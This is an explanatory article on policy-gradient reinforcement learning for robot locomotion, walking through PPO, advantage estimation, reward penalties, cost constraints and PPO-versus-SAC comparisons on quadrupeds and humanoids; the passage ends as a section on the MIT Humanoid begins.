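# Policy-gradient methods for safe reinforcement learning in robotics

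## How policy gradients train a robot policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training algorithm changes the program to make higher scores more likely. Policy-gradient methods are training algorithms that adjust the program's behaviour directly. That behaviour is defined by a policy, a function that turns what a robot senses into a probability distribution over its actions. The methods use sampled behaviour to estimate how a small change in the policy's parameters would change the average score. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) presented this approach as an alternative to the standard one of the time, which estimated how good each situation was and derived the behaviour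 from those estimates.

The best-known algorithm in this family is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular algorithms for on-policy learning, in which each update uses only data that the current policy has just produced.

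Policy gradients suit robots because a score for walking is much easier to write down than the right motor command for a foot that has just slipped on a stair. But training improves whatever the score measures, and a heavy robot can score well while wearing out its gearboxes or striking a bystander. Designers therefore have to include safety in the score, build a separate limit into the training algorithm, or add a safety device outside the learned policy.

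### State, action and reward on one robot

ANYmal is a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained it in simulation to follow velocity commands over slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. Their set-up illustrates what each term of the theory means for a real robot.

The state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including the friction under each foot and the exact shape of the ground. A robot never has all of this information. It has only an observation, which here consists of the velocity of its body, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of every joint, the previous action, and 108 measurements of terrain height around it. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction between simulated robots and left it out of the observation, so the policy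 had to learn movements that work on both slippery and rough ground. Papers in the field usually write *s* for the policy's input even when it is only an observation, as do the formulas here.

Each action is a set of desired joint positions, which the policy outputs fifty times per second. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller at each joint turns the gap between the desired and actual positions into a torque and damps the motion, like a spring with a shock absorber.

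Joint positions vary continuously, so the policy cannot list a probability for every possible action. The usual solution is a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. For each joint the network outputs a mean μ, its current best guess at the target, and a standard deviation σ sets how widely the sampled targets scatter around that guess. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a course on reinforcement learning, gives the two computations that such a policy has to support. To sample an action, the program draws random noise *z* and computes *a* = μ + σ*z*. To train, it needs the logarithm of the probability density of the sampled action, which for *k* joints is

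$$\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac{(a_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + 2\log\sigma_i + \log 2\pi\right),$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the network. Both are cheap, and the second has a simple derivative. The noise also does the exploring: it makes the robot try targets slightly to either side of its best guess, and nearby targets mostly produce similar movements, so the search is a fairly gentle one.

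The reward is one number per time step. Rudin and colleagues added up nine reward terms, each multiplied by its own reward weight. The main terms reward the robot for matching the commanded velocity, and others are penalties (negative terms) for high torque, abrupt joint motion, and collisions of the knees or shanks. A collision only lowers the total, so enough reward for matching the commanded velocity can offset it.

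The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory τ, the whole sequence of states and actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t .$$

The discount factor γ keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and determines how far ahead consequences matter. Rudin and colleagues used γ = 0.99. At fifty steps per second, a reward one second away counts for about 61 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. Training will therefore do little to discourage a habit that overheats a motor after a minute, unless some reward term penalizes it earlier.

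### The gradient and its noise

The goal is to choose θ so that the expected return, *J*(θ), is as large as possible. Gradient ascent does this in small steps, each in the direction in which *J* rises fastest. The obstacle is that θ affects the return only through the trajectories it makes more or less likely. The probability of one trajectory is

$$P(\tau\mid\theta) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

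where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states and *P*(s′|s,a) stands for the physics. The way round the obstacle is a piece of school calculus. The derivative of log *x* is 1/*x*, so the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

$$\nabla_\theta J = \int \nabla_\theta P(\tau\mid\theta)\,R(\tau)\,d\tau = \int P(\tau\mid\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(\tau\mid\theta)\,R(\tau)\,d\tau = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R(\tau)\Big].$$

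The last step works because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the starting state and the physics drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. The result is an average over trajectories, which we can estimate by running the policy. We do not need to differentiate the physics of a foot hitting a step, which would be difficult because contact forces jump abruptly.

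Suppose a Gaussian policy has a mean target of 0.50 radians for a knee, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and samples a target of 0.60. The derivative of the log-density with respect to the mean is (0.60 − 0.50)/0.10² = 10. The update therefore moves the mean towards 0.60 if the return is positive and away from 0.60 if the return is negative.

The gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) explains that the noise grows with the length of the task, because the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of everything before and after it. Summing rewards only from the action onward removes some of this noise. An action cannot influence earlier rewards, so leaving them out does not change the estimate's average.

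Subtracting a baseline from the returns reduces the noise in the gradient estimate even more. For example, suppose a robot chooses between two footholds, A and B, with equal probability, and a single parameter raises the probability of A. A leads to a return of 101 and B to 99. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a sample of A contributes +50.5 and a sample of B contributes −49.5. The true gradient is their average, 0.5, so each sample is off by 50, a hundred times the true gradient. With a baseline of 100 subtracted from both returns, A contributes 0.5 × 1 and B contributes −0.5 × −1. Both now equal the true gradient of 0.5, so the estimate in this example has no noise.

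Subtracting any number that depends only on the state is harmless in this way, because the probabilities of all actions must still add up to one and a uniform push on all of them cancels out. As OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter of the same course on policy optimisation, explains, the most common choice is the value function *V*(s), the return to expect from a state if the robot keeps following its current policy. With *Q*(s,a) for the return to expect after taking a particular action first, the advantage is

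$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The advantage measures how much better an action turns out than the policy's average from the same state. Schulman and colleagues note that weighting the gradient by the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. Because the advantage is relative, it can be positive even when the outcome is bad. If the robot usually falls hard from some state, an action that makes it fall a little less hard has a positive advantage, and training makes that action more likely.

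In practice nobody knows *V*, so a second neural network, the critic, learns to predict it. The quantity δₜ = rₜ + γ*V*(sₜ₊₁) − *V*(sₜ) then gives a one-step estimate of the advantage: the reward received plus the value of where the robot ended up, less the value of where it was. It has little noise, but any error in the critic goes straight into it. Adding up all later rewards instead avoids the critic's errors and brings the noise back. Generalized advantage estimation, the method of the 2015 paper, blends the two:

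$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},$$

with λ between 0 (trust the critic) and 1 (trust the observed rewards). Schulman and colleagues regard systematic error as the worse evil of the two, since no quantity of extra data removes it and it can steer training to a poor solution. Rudin and colleagues used λ = 0.95. Together with γ = 0.99 this gives an effective window of about seventeen steps, a third of a second, which fits their observation that training struggled when each robot contributed fewer than about twenty-five consecutive steps.

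The critic can also be wrong because the simulator resets every robot after twenty seconds. A critic that does not receive the elapsed time as an input cannot predict the reset, so a robot that is walking well appears to lose all its future reward at a random moment. Rudin and colleagues corrected this by adding the critic's estimate of the missing future reward at each time-out, and total reward rose by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

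### PPO's clipped objective

The gradient formula holds only for the policy that collected the data. Each update changes the policy, so the old batch no longer reliably shows which direction improves it. OpenAI warns in its course that continuing to optimise on the same batch can keep improving the training loss while the robot's actual performance collapses. However, collecting new data takes simulation time, so using each batch only once is wasteful.

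An earlier algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), allowed a larger step by maximising an estimate of the improvement subject to a hard limit on the KL divergence between old and new policy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Solving that constrained problem at every update is laborious, and *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls TRPO highly inefficient for this reason. PPO replaces the constraint with a change to the objective itself. Let

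$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

be the ratio of the new to the old probability of the action the robot took, and let *u* be the same ratio cut off at 1 − ε below and 1 + ε above, where ε is often 0.2. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(w\hat A,\ u\hat A)\big],$$

which is the average, over all samples in the batch, of the smaller of the two products.

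Suppose an update raises an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.3. The ratio is 1.5, and the clipped ratio is 1.2. If the advantage is +1, the two candidates are 1.5 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. That value stays at 1.2 however much further the probability rises, so this sample has no gradient left. If the advantage is −1, the candidates are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.5, which still changes with the ratio. The gradient survives and pushes the probability back down. The same arithmetic works in mirror image when the probability falls:

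| Probability of the action | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → 0.3 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 0.2 → 0.3 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | kept |
| 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | kept |
| 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

A sample stops contributing to the gradient once the update has moved the policy far in the direction that improves the objective for that sample, but it still contributes fully if the update has moved the policy the wrong way. Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic bound because it leaves out the benefit of a large change but includes the harm.

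With Gaussian joint targets, the ratio compares densities and is sensitive to small changes in the mean. In the earlier knee example, with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a sampled target of 0.60, moving the mean by about one degree, from 0.50 to 0.52 radians, raises the ratio to 1.197. For a whole robot, the ratios of the joints multiply.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best variant that instead subtracted a penalty on KL divergence averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39, worse than random. One task, a two-legged runner named HalfCheetah, made that last average negative, so it overstates the damage on a typical task. Clipping's lead over the KL penalty is also modest for so few seeds,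 and the evidence for it is weaker because Schulman and colleagues tuned the settings on the same tasks they report. The need for some restraint on how far each update moves the policy seems well supported.

Training repeats a loop of collecting data with the current policy, estimating advantages, and taking several optimisation passes over the batch. The resulting policy becomes the "old" policy for the next round. In the ANYmal set-up, 4,096 simulated robots each take 24 steps, about half a second of walking, which gives 98,304 samples. The optimiser makes five passes over this batch, split into four chunks per pass, for a total of twenty gradient steps. Training runs for 1,500 rounds. A small bonus for randomness keeps σ from shrinking too early.

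Clipping does not guarantee that the ratio stays within the range. It stops a sample's own gradient from pushing the ratio further out, but the parameters are shared, so gradients from other samples can still do so. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region. Rudin and colleagues also limited policy updates with a rule that automatically lowers the learning rate whenever the KL divergence of an update exceeds twice its target.

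The more important limit for safety is that the formula measures changes in probabilities and has no term for force, speed or distance to a person. A new policy that slams a foot into the ground exactly as the old one did has a ratio of 1 throughout, so it stays within the clip range. A one-degree shift in a joint target is harmless on flat ground but may determine whether the robot falls at the edge of a stair. PPO learns about danger only through the advantage, which depends on the reward.

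### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

A policy trained from scratch begins with random network weights, so it must find its first useful behaviour by chance. It can learn from these accidental successes only if they receive higher returns than failures. When every attempt gets the same return, all true advantages are zero and the gradient gives no direction for improvement, however many robots run in parallel. Designers therefore reward partial progress, such as moving at nearly the commanded speed, and arrange the tasks by difficulty. Rudin and colleagues started their robots on easy ground. They moved each robot to a harder level once it had walked off the edge of its terrain tile, or back to an easier one if it covered less than half the distance its command required. Because the policy learns all its behaviour from the reward, gaps in the reward lead to flawed behaviour. The ANYmal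 policies always learned to trot, but often with a dragging leg or an odd body height until Rudin's team adjusted the reward weights.

Fine-tuning begins with a policy that already does something sensible, commonly one that behaviour cloning has trained to imitate human demonstrations. The first useful behaviour then comes from the demonstrators, and the reward can be much sparser: a single point for a finished task is enough if the cloned policy finishes it now and then. Reinforcement learning raises the frequency of what already works, and it can correct mistakes that the demonstrations never showed how to recover from. (The formulas need adapting where the policy lacks a simple log-probability, as with diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random sample in several steps.)

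Fine-tuning can lose any behaviour in the demonstrations that the reward does not cover. A person who teaches a robot arm to insert a peg usually approaches slowly and keeps clear of the fixture, and the cloned policy inherits some of this behaviour. If the reward depends only on insertion, with a discount that favours finishing early, the objective encourages dropping the slow approach. PPO's clipping gives little protection because it compares each policy only with the one from the previous round, not with the original clone. An action that starts with a probability of 1 per cent and grows by a fifth of its value in every round reaches 38 per cent after twenty rounds. A KL penalty relative to the cloned policy would keep training closer to the demonstrations, but would also preserve their faults.

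The start of fine-tuning is also risky because behaviour cloning trains a policy but no critic. The first advantage estimates may be close to random, and updates based on them can damage a competent policy before the critic becomes accurate. A policy with random weights does not face this risk because it has no learned behaviour to damage.

### Costs and budgets

A penalty term expresses safety as an exchange rate: so much torque, or so many collisions, against so much speed. The alternative is to count unsafe events separately and limit them. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard formulation, which goes back to the mathematician Eitan Altman. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount, with the property that the next state depends only on the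 present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions *c*⁽ⁱ⁾(s,a), for example 1 whenever a knee strikes the ground and 0 otherwise, and a cost budget *d*ᵢ for each. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c^{(i)}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c^{(i)}(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i\quad\text{for every } i .$$

The feasible set contains the policies that stay within every budget, and the best policy is the one in that set with the highest return. The designer now only has to specify how many collisions are tolerable, not how much extra speed would offset a collision.

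The two formulations are closer than they look. For a single cost, the usual solution method subtracts it from the reward with a multiplier λ and trains on

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,c(s,a),$$

which for any fixed λ is an ordinary reward with a penalty of weight λ. The difference lies in who sets the number. An engineer chooses a penalty weight in advance, whereas a Lagrangian algorithm such as PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ during training according to whether the measured cost is above or below the budget. PPO itself works on the combined signal in the same way in both cases.

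Discounting makes later collisions count less toward the budget. With γ = 0.99 at fifty steps per second, a collision after ten seconds uses less than a hundredth as much of the budget as one at the start. An undiscounted count over an episode of fixed length is easier to interpret, because a safety engineer can judge whether a limit such as "at most two collisions in twenty seconds, on average" is strict enough.

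A policy can meet a constraint on average and still exceed the budget in some runs. Suppose a fast gait causes four collisions per run, a slow gait causes none, and the budget is one. A policy that picks the fast gait at random in a quarter of its runs meets the budget exactly, but the robot still collides four times in each of those runs. Kushwaha and colleagues report Altman's result that the optimal policy of a finite CMDP may have to randomise when there are several constraints.

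### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word "safe" for at least three properties, and a result about one of them is little evidence for the others.

*Few violations during training* means a low total number of unsafe events from the first random movement to the last update. This matters when a physical robot does the learning but hardly matters in simulation, where the ANYmal policy learned from robots that fell on their bellies and were back on their feet after the next reset. Training with many falls can still produce a careful policy, and a learner that avoided all risk during training may not have learned how to handle stairs.

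A solution to a CMDP must have *few violations on average after training*, written as *J*_c(π) ≤ *d*. This average is taken over many runs and applies to the conditions under which it was measured. A policy that stays within the limit in simulation may exceed it on hardware, where friction, delays and sensor errors differ.

*No violation on any run* requires *c*(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ *d* at every time step, with probability one. Kushwaha and colleagues give torque limits as an example, since exceeding one even once can permanently damage the hardware. They add that such hard limits are difficult to learn, so designers often enforce them with a separate filter that checks or corrects each action before it reaches the motors. A Gaussian policy has this difficulty because it gives every joint target a positive density, however extreme, so training can make a dangerous target very improbable but cannot exclude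 it. A clamp on the network's output can exclude the dangerous targets that the designer has correctly identified.

Tests cannot establish this last property either. If a robot completes 100 independent runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3 per cent per run, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

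## A quadruped trained from scratch with penalty terms

When Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal in 2021, the main obstacle to learned walking was training time. Earlier quadruped policies had taken 12 hours to train for robots that walked blind and 82 to 120 hours for robots that could perceive the terrain. The new set-up trained a policy on one workstation graphics card in less than four minutes for flat ground and less than twenty for slopes, stairs and obstacles. Rudin's team aimed for short training runs rather than the most robust policy, so that an engineer could change a reward weight and see the effect within half an hour. Quadruped researchers in 2026 still use much of the method.

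### Training in simulation

The speed came from Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that computes the physics on the same graphics card that runs the policy network. Older simulators ran on the main processor, and moving data between the two chips could take fifty times as long as the graphics card's own calculations. Over 1,500 updates, the 4,096 simulated robots collected about 147 million steps, as many as a single robot would collect in 34 days of walking.

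Adding robots helps only up to a point. At a fixed batch size, more robots means fewer consecutive steps from each. Rudin and colleagues varied the number from 128 to 16,384 and found that performance dropped sharply when the rollouts became too short to include an action's consequences. Performance also declined as the number of robots became small, but more slowly, probably because successive steps of one robot are similar and add little information. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots with a batch of roughly 100,000 or 200,000 steps.

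The terrain curriculum raised the stair steps from 5 to 20 cm and the slopes from level to 25 degrees. The policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs after 500 updates, but it needed about 1,000 to climb stairs at the hardest level. Robots that completed the hardest level went back to a random level, which kept easy terrain in the training data and prevented the policy from forgetting how to cross it.

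The simulator also varied the physics, which is called domain randomisation. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so the policy trains on many slightly different simulations in the hope that their range covers the real conditions. Each simulated ANYmal had its own friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25. Every ten seconds, a push changed its horizontal velocity by up to 1 m/s along each axis. The simulator added random noise to the observations, including errors of up to 10 cm in each terrain height. ANYmal's motors drive the joints through springs, which are hard to model, so a small neural network predicted the torque that each position command would produce.

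### From simulation to the robot

In simulation, the policy climbed and descended 20 cm steps with a success rate of nearly 100 per cent at a commanded 0.75 m/s. Scattered obstacles were harder, and the success rate fell steadily as they grew. The robots could not climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees, but they learned to slide down them with moderate success. A run counted as a success if the robot crossed the terrain without its body touching the ground, even if there were several knee strikes.

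For the physical robot, the team froze the policy and sent its joint targets straight to the motors, without a filter or any check on limits. The robot walked up and down stairs and over obstacles. Its terrain map, built from laser scans, was much worse than the simulated one, and the robot became less reliable, mainly at high speed, so the team capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s. The noise in training probably did not prepare the policy for this problem, because it shifted each height separately, whereas a drifting map can misplace a whole stair.

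The cap is a safety measure outside the policy, and it dealt with a fault that no penalty had covered. The hardware tests, which Rudin and colleagues describe and show on video, establish that a policy trained in twenty minutes can work on a real robot. They do not report how many trials they ran or how many times the robot fell, so the policy's failure rate is unknown.

### Task terms and penalties

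Because there was no filter between the policy and the motors, any protection for the robot's joints had to come from the reward. The table lists the nine reward terms from 2021 beside the weights that Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) used for two ANYmal models in *Bridging the Gap*. Negative weights mark penalties.

| Reward term | Weight, 2021 | Weight, 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded horizontal velocity | 1 | 1 | task |
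| Matching the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | task |
| Time each foot spends in the air | 2 | 0.125 | gait |
| Vertical body velocity, squared | −4 | −2 | gait |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 | −0.05 | gait |
| Joint motion, squared | −0.001 | −0.00000025 | hardware |
| Joint torque, squared | −0.00002 | −0.00001 | hardware |
| Change in joint targets, squared | −0.25 | −0.01 | hardware |
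| Collisions of knees, shanks and the like | −0.001 | −1 | hardware |

The last column is a judgement about what each term does. Torque loads the gears and heats the motors, and squaring it makes sense because a motor's heat grows roughly with the square of its torque. High joint acceleration strains the same parts. An abrupt change in a joint target creates a gap between the desired and actual positions, which the PD controller turns into a jolt of torque. Collisions can cause damage. The terms for vertical motion and for rolling and pitching keep the body steady. The air-time term encourages longer steps, and Rudin's team added it to improve the gait's appearance.

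Penalties for safety and penalties for smooth motion overlap. Rudin and colleagues introduced the penalties on torque, acceleration, target changes and collisions to obtain "a smoother, more natural motion". They did not present them as protection, but a steadier body also falls less. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes both uses, with engineers adding physical limits to the reward as costs alongside terms that regularise the movement.

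Their catalogue of common terms includes two that resemble those above but penalize different things. One is a penalty on mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by joint speed. A leg that holds the robot up without moving uses no mechanical power, but its motors still heat up, so a torque penalty covers this load and a power penalty does not. The other is a penalty on action smoothness, $\lVert a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}\rVert$. This term does not penalize a joint target that moves at constant speed, although a penalty on every change would. It therefore allows fast, even movements and discourages jerky ones.

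The printed 2021 weight for joint motion is probably a mistake or uses another scale. At that value, twelve joints that each accelerate at 10 rad/s² would incur a penalty of 1.2 per step, more than the reward for perfect velocity tracking. Even a joint that swings a quarter of a radian to each side twice a second peaks near 40 rad/s². The collision weight may have the same problem, since at 0.001 the penalty for a knee strike would be a thousandth of the reward for good tracking. At the 2026 weight, the penalty equals the reward for perfect tracking in that step.

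None of these penalties contains a limit. The torque term sums squares over all joints, so twelve joints at 10 Nm receive about the same penalty as one joint at 35 Nm with the rest idle, even if 35 Nm would damage that joint. For humanoids, Sabatini and colleagues included a term that is zero until a joint comes within a set margin of the end of its range, and grows from there. They do not list this term in their quadruped settings. For the three small Unitree quadrupeds in the study, the A1, Go1 and Go2, they also list no collision penalty, so a knee strike on those robots is not directly penalized.

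### What a newton-metre is worth

The weights for the small Unitree robots show how training trades speed against wear. If *e* is the error in horizontal velocity in metres per second and τ is the torque at each joint, the two relevant terms are

$$r = 1.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{0.5^2}\right) - 0.0002\sum_{i=1}^{12}\tau_i^2 .$$

Suppose a robot moves 0.5 m/s slower than commanded and could reduce the error to 0.1 m/s by doubling the torque at all twelve joints from 10 to 20 Nm. The tracking term would rise from 0.55 to 1.44, a gain of 0.89 per step, while the torque term would fall from −0.24 to −0.96, a loss of 0.72. With everything else equal, the higher-torque gait scores 0.17 more, so PPO will make it more likely. If the torque weight were doubled, the loss would be 1.44 and training would favour the slower gait. The two gaits score equally at a weight of about 0.00025, a quarter above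 the published value.

The tracking term has a maximum, but the torque penalty can grow without limit. Removing the last 0.1 m/s of error adds 0.06 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for raising the joint torques from 20 to only 20.6 Nm. The incentive to use more torque is also weak when the robot is far from its commanded speed. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 m/s receives 0.03 from the tracking term, and a slight improvement adds little. The incentive is strongest at errors of a few tenths of a metre per second.

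With the ANYmal weights of 2026, the same improvement in speed is worth 0.59, and the torque weight is twenty times smaller. Torque could then rise from 10 to 71 Nm per joint before the penalty cancelled the gain. A lower torque weight is reasonable because ANYmal is much heavier than the Unitree robots and needs larger torques, but the published settings suggest no common rule for choosing it. Rudin and colleagues reduced the torque penalty when they moved from ANYmal to the A1, which has a quarter of the mass, whereas the 2026 settings penalize torque more on the lighter robots. Neither weight is derived from the torque that the gearbox can survive. Engineers find such values by trial, sometimes with systematic sweeps, or avoid the choice by replacing the penalty with a constraint.

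### A fall as a penalty

Falling reduces the robot's total reward, although the table lists no penalty for it. Rudin and colleagues treated contact between the robot's body and the ground as a crash and ended the episode. The correction for time-outs does not apply to crashes, so the robot loses all the reward it would have earned by staying upright.

With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 100. A small Unitree robot that follows its commands perfectly earns up to 2.25 per step from its two tracking terms, so a fall can lose it as much as 225. The extra torque in the example above reduces the reward by 0.72 per step, or 18 over half a second. A burst of torque that prevents a fall therefore loses much less reward than the fall could, and a well-trained policy should strain the motors to keep the robot upright. Most engineers would want that order of priorities,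 but it means the torque penalty has the least influence when the loads are highest.

The size of this implicit penalty depends on how well the robot is doing. Suppose a robot is commanded to walk straight ahead at 1 m/s but stands still with 20 Nm of torque in every joint. At each step it earns 0.03 for velocity and 0.75 for not turning, and loses 0.96 for torque, for a total reward of −0.18. Standing there indefinitely would give a discounted return of −18. Falling would end these losses, so its advantage in this state is positive and PPO makes it more likely.

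Designers have several ways to prevent this. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) gives the robot a small reward for every step in which it has not fallen, and starts with low penalty weights that rise as the episodes get longer. Sabatini and colleagues subtract 200 when a humanoid fails. The two tracking terms for their H1 robot give at most 2 per step, so this penalty roughly doubles what the robot loses by falling when it has been walking perfectly. The penalty stays the same when the robot is getting no reward. Their quadruped settings list no such penalty. *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) uses a much smaller value of −0.2, but applies it when any part of the body other than a foot touches the ground, or when the robot hits itself.

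Raising the penalties during training can also make the robot worse at its task. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) tests PPO on a humanoid with such a schedule. Velocity tracking came closest to its target after about 11 minutes, then got worse as the penalty weights rose.

### The recipe in 2026

*SleepWalking* (2026), on quadrupeds that walk without seeing the terrain, uses the same number of robots, batch size, episode length and progressively harder terrain as the 2021 setup. It trains for longer, at 6,000 updates, and includes stairs up to 25 cm. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) also trains 4,096 robots in Isaac Gym, using standard PPO and a curriculum that adds gaps up to 55 cm wide. An episode ends if a thigh touches the ground. The policy must learn several gaits on all the terrains, and training takes a few hours.

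The recipe has also worked in a different simulator and on a different robot. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trains a 68 kg quadruped named Kyon in MuJoCo, using 8,192 simulated copies. It keeps the 20-second episodes and the 50 decisions per second, but clips the PPO ratio at 0.3 instead of 0.2 and discounts more steeply, with γ = 0.97. With that discount, a robot that falls loses about 33 steps of reward instead of 100, so the same reset deters falling less.

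Randomised physics has expanded the most. Rudin's team varied friction, pushes and sensor noise, and Seo and colleagues also vary the robot's mass, the gains of its joint controllers and the delay before an action takes effect. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, even disable motors during training. Penalties could not teach a robot to stay up after a motor failure in a simulator where motors never fail. Their robot is a Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back, which makes it easier to tip over. They found that simulated faults alone were not enough and added a network that infers from recent joint movements which motor has failed. When one leg joint lost all its torque in simulation, the robot stayed up in 81 per cent of trials on average over six joints, compared with 53 per cent without the added network and 29 per cent for an earlier controller with no provision for faults. The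 policy also worked on the physical robot without further training.

### PPO and SAC

PPO discards each batch after a few passes. Off-policy methods instead keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, including data from much older versions of the policy. In Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy method, the critic estimates *Q*(s,a) instead of *V*(s), and the policy is trained to favor actions with a high *Q*, with a bonus for randomness. Ha and colleagues explain that locomotion researchers preferred PPO because it converged to the best policies and they could supply the large amount of data it needs. SAC was also less stable, because its critic learns from targets that contain its own predictions, so errors can compound.

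SAC has caught up with PPO in the past year. Sabatini and colleagues compared the two on five quadrupeds and two humanoids, using reward functions that engineers had designed for PPO. SAC matched PPO's return on the quadrupeds and exceeded it on the humanoids. To achieve this, they started with small random movements, handled time-outs correctly, and trained the critic on five steps of reward at a time. But SAC took longer to train, since it made 200 gradient steps per round where PPO made 20, and its results varied more between random seeds.

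Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *FlashSAC* that their version of SAC performed about as well as PPO on a set of simple tasks that included quadruped walking, although PPO had received four times as many simulated steps. On humanoids and many-jointed hands, FlashSAC was well ahead. A physical Unitree G1 humanoid walked stably on flat ground after 20 minutes of simulated training with FlashSAC, compared with about three hours for PPO. To climb 15 cm stairs, it needed about four hours of training with FlashSAC and nearly twenty with PPO. Both methods used the same reward terms and weights. Seo and colleagues trained humanoids to walk in 15 minutes with off-policy methods, and found that PPO struggled when pushes came every one to three seconds. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), a simulated runner covered about 100 metres in ten seconds after roughly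 12 hours of training with SAC. PPO took 36 to 48 hours and reached about 60 metres.

Most of these comparisons come from teams that were proposing an off-policy method and had more reason to tune it than to tune PPO. In contrast, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that PPO often reached good performance sooner than SAC on standard control tasks. However, PPO ran with 2,048 parallel simulations and SAC ran in its default configuration, so PPO's advantage may come from the parallel simulation. Off-policy training probably does have an advantage for humanoids, since several teams found one. For quadrupeds, the evidence suggests that both approaches reach similar final performance, but it doesn't settle which trains faster.

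Switching from PPO to SAC affects safety because SAC bounds the joint targets. PPO's Gaussian policy can sample any target, while SAC squashes its samples into a fixed interval. Sabatini and colleagues set that interval from each joint's range of motion, so the policy cannot choose a target beyond it. They did this to make exploration manageable. The bounds limit only the target, so a joint can still overshoot. An interval that is too narrow also weakens the robot, because the PD controller produces torque from the gap between the target and the joint's position. Seo and colleagues recommend removing the bounds if the robot cannot push hard enough.

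Every fall can cause damage when learning takes place on the physical robot. A method that reuses its data also helps here, because it needs fewer trials and so probably leads to fewer falls. Sabatini and colleagues give this as the purpose of their work, but they tested only in simulation.

The reward matters as much under SAC as under PPO. Sabatini and colleagues found that policies with a high final reward did not always produce natural movement on the G1, and they suggest that the reward may need revision.

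## How reward weights change the way a humanoid walks

Engineers usually set reward weights by trial and error, so it matters how much a wrong weight harms performance. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested this on a simulated running humanoid. They scaled the weights of three posture rewards from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. They then repeated the sweep with the same rewards in potential-based form, which in theory cannot change which policy is best.

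### The robot and its reward

The MIT Humanoid has 18 joints. Jeon and colleagues fixed the arms and trained a policy that sets new targets for the ten leg joints 100 times per second. They used PPO with mostly the same simulator and settings as for ANYmal. Training takes 1,000 updates, or about half an hour, and the robot learns to run at up to about 3.5 m/s.

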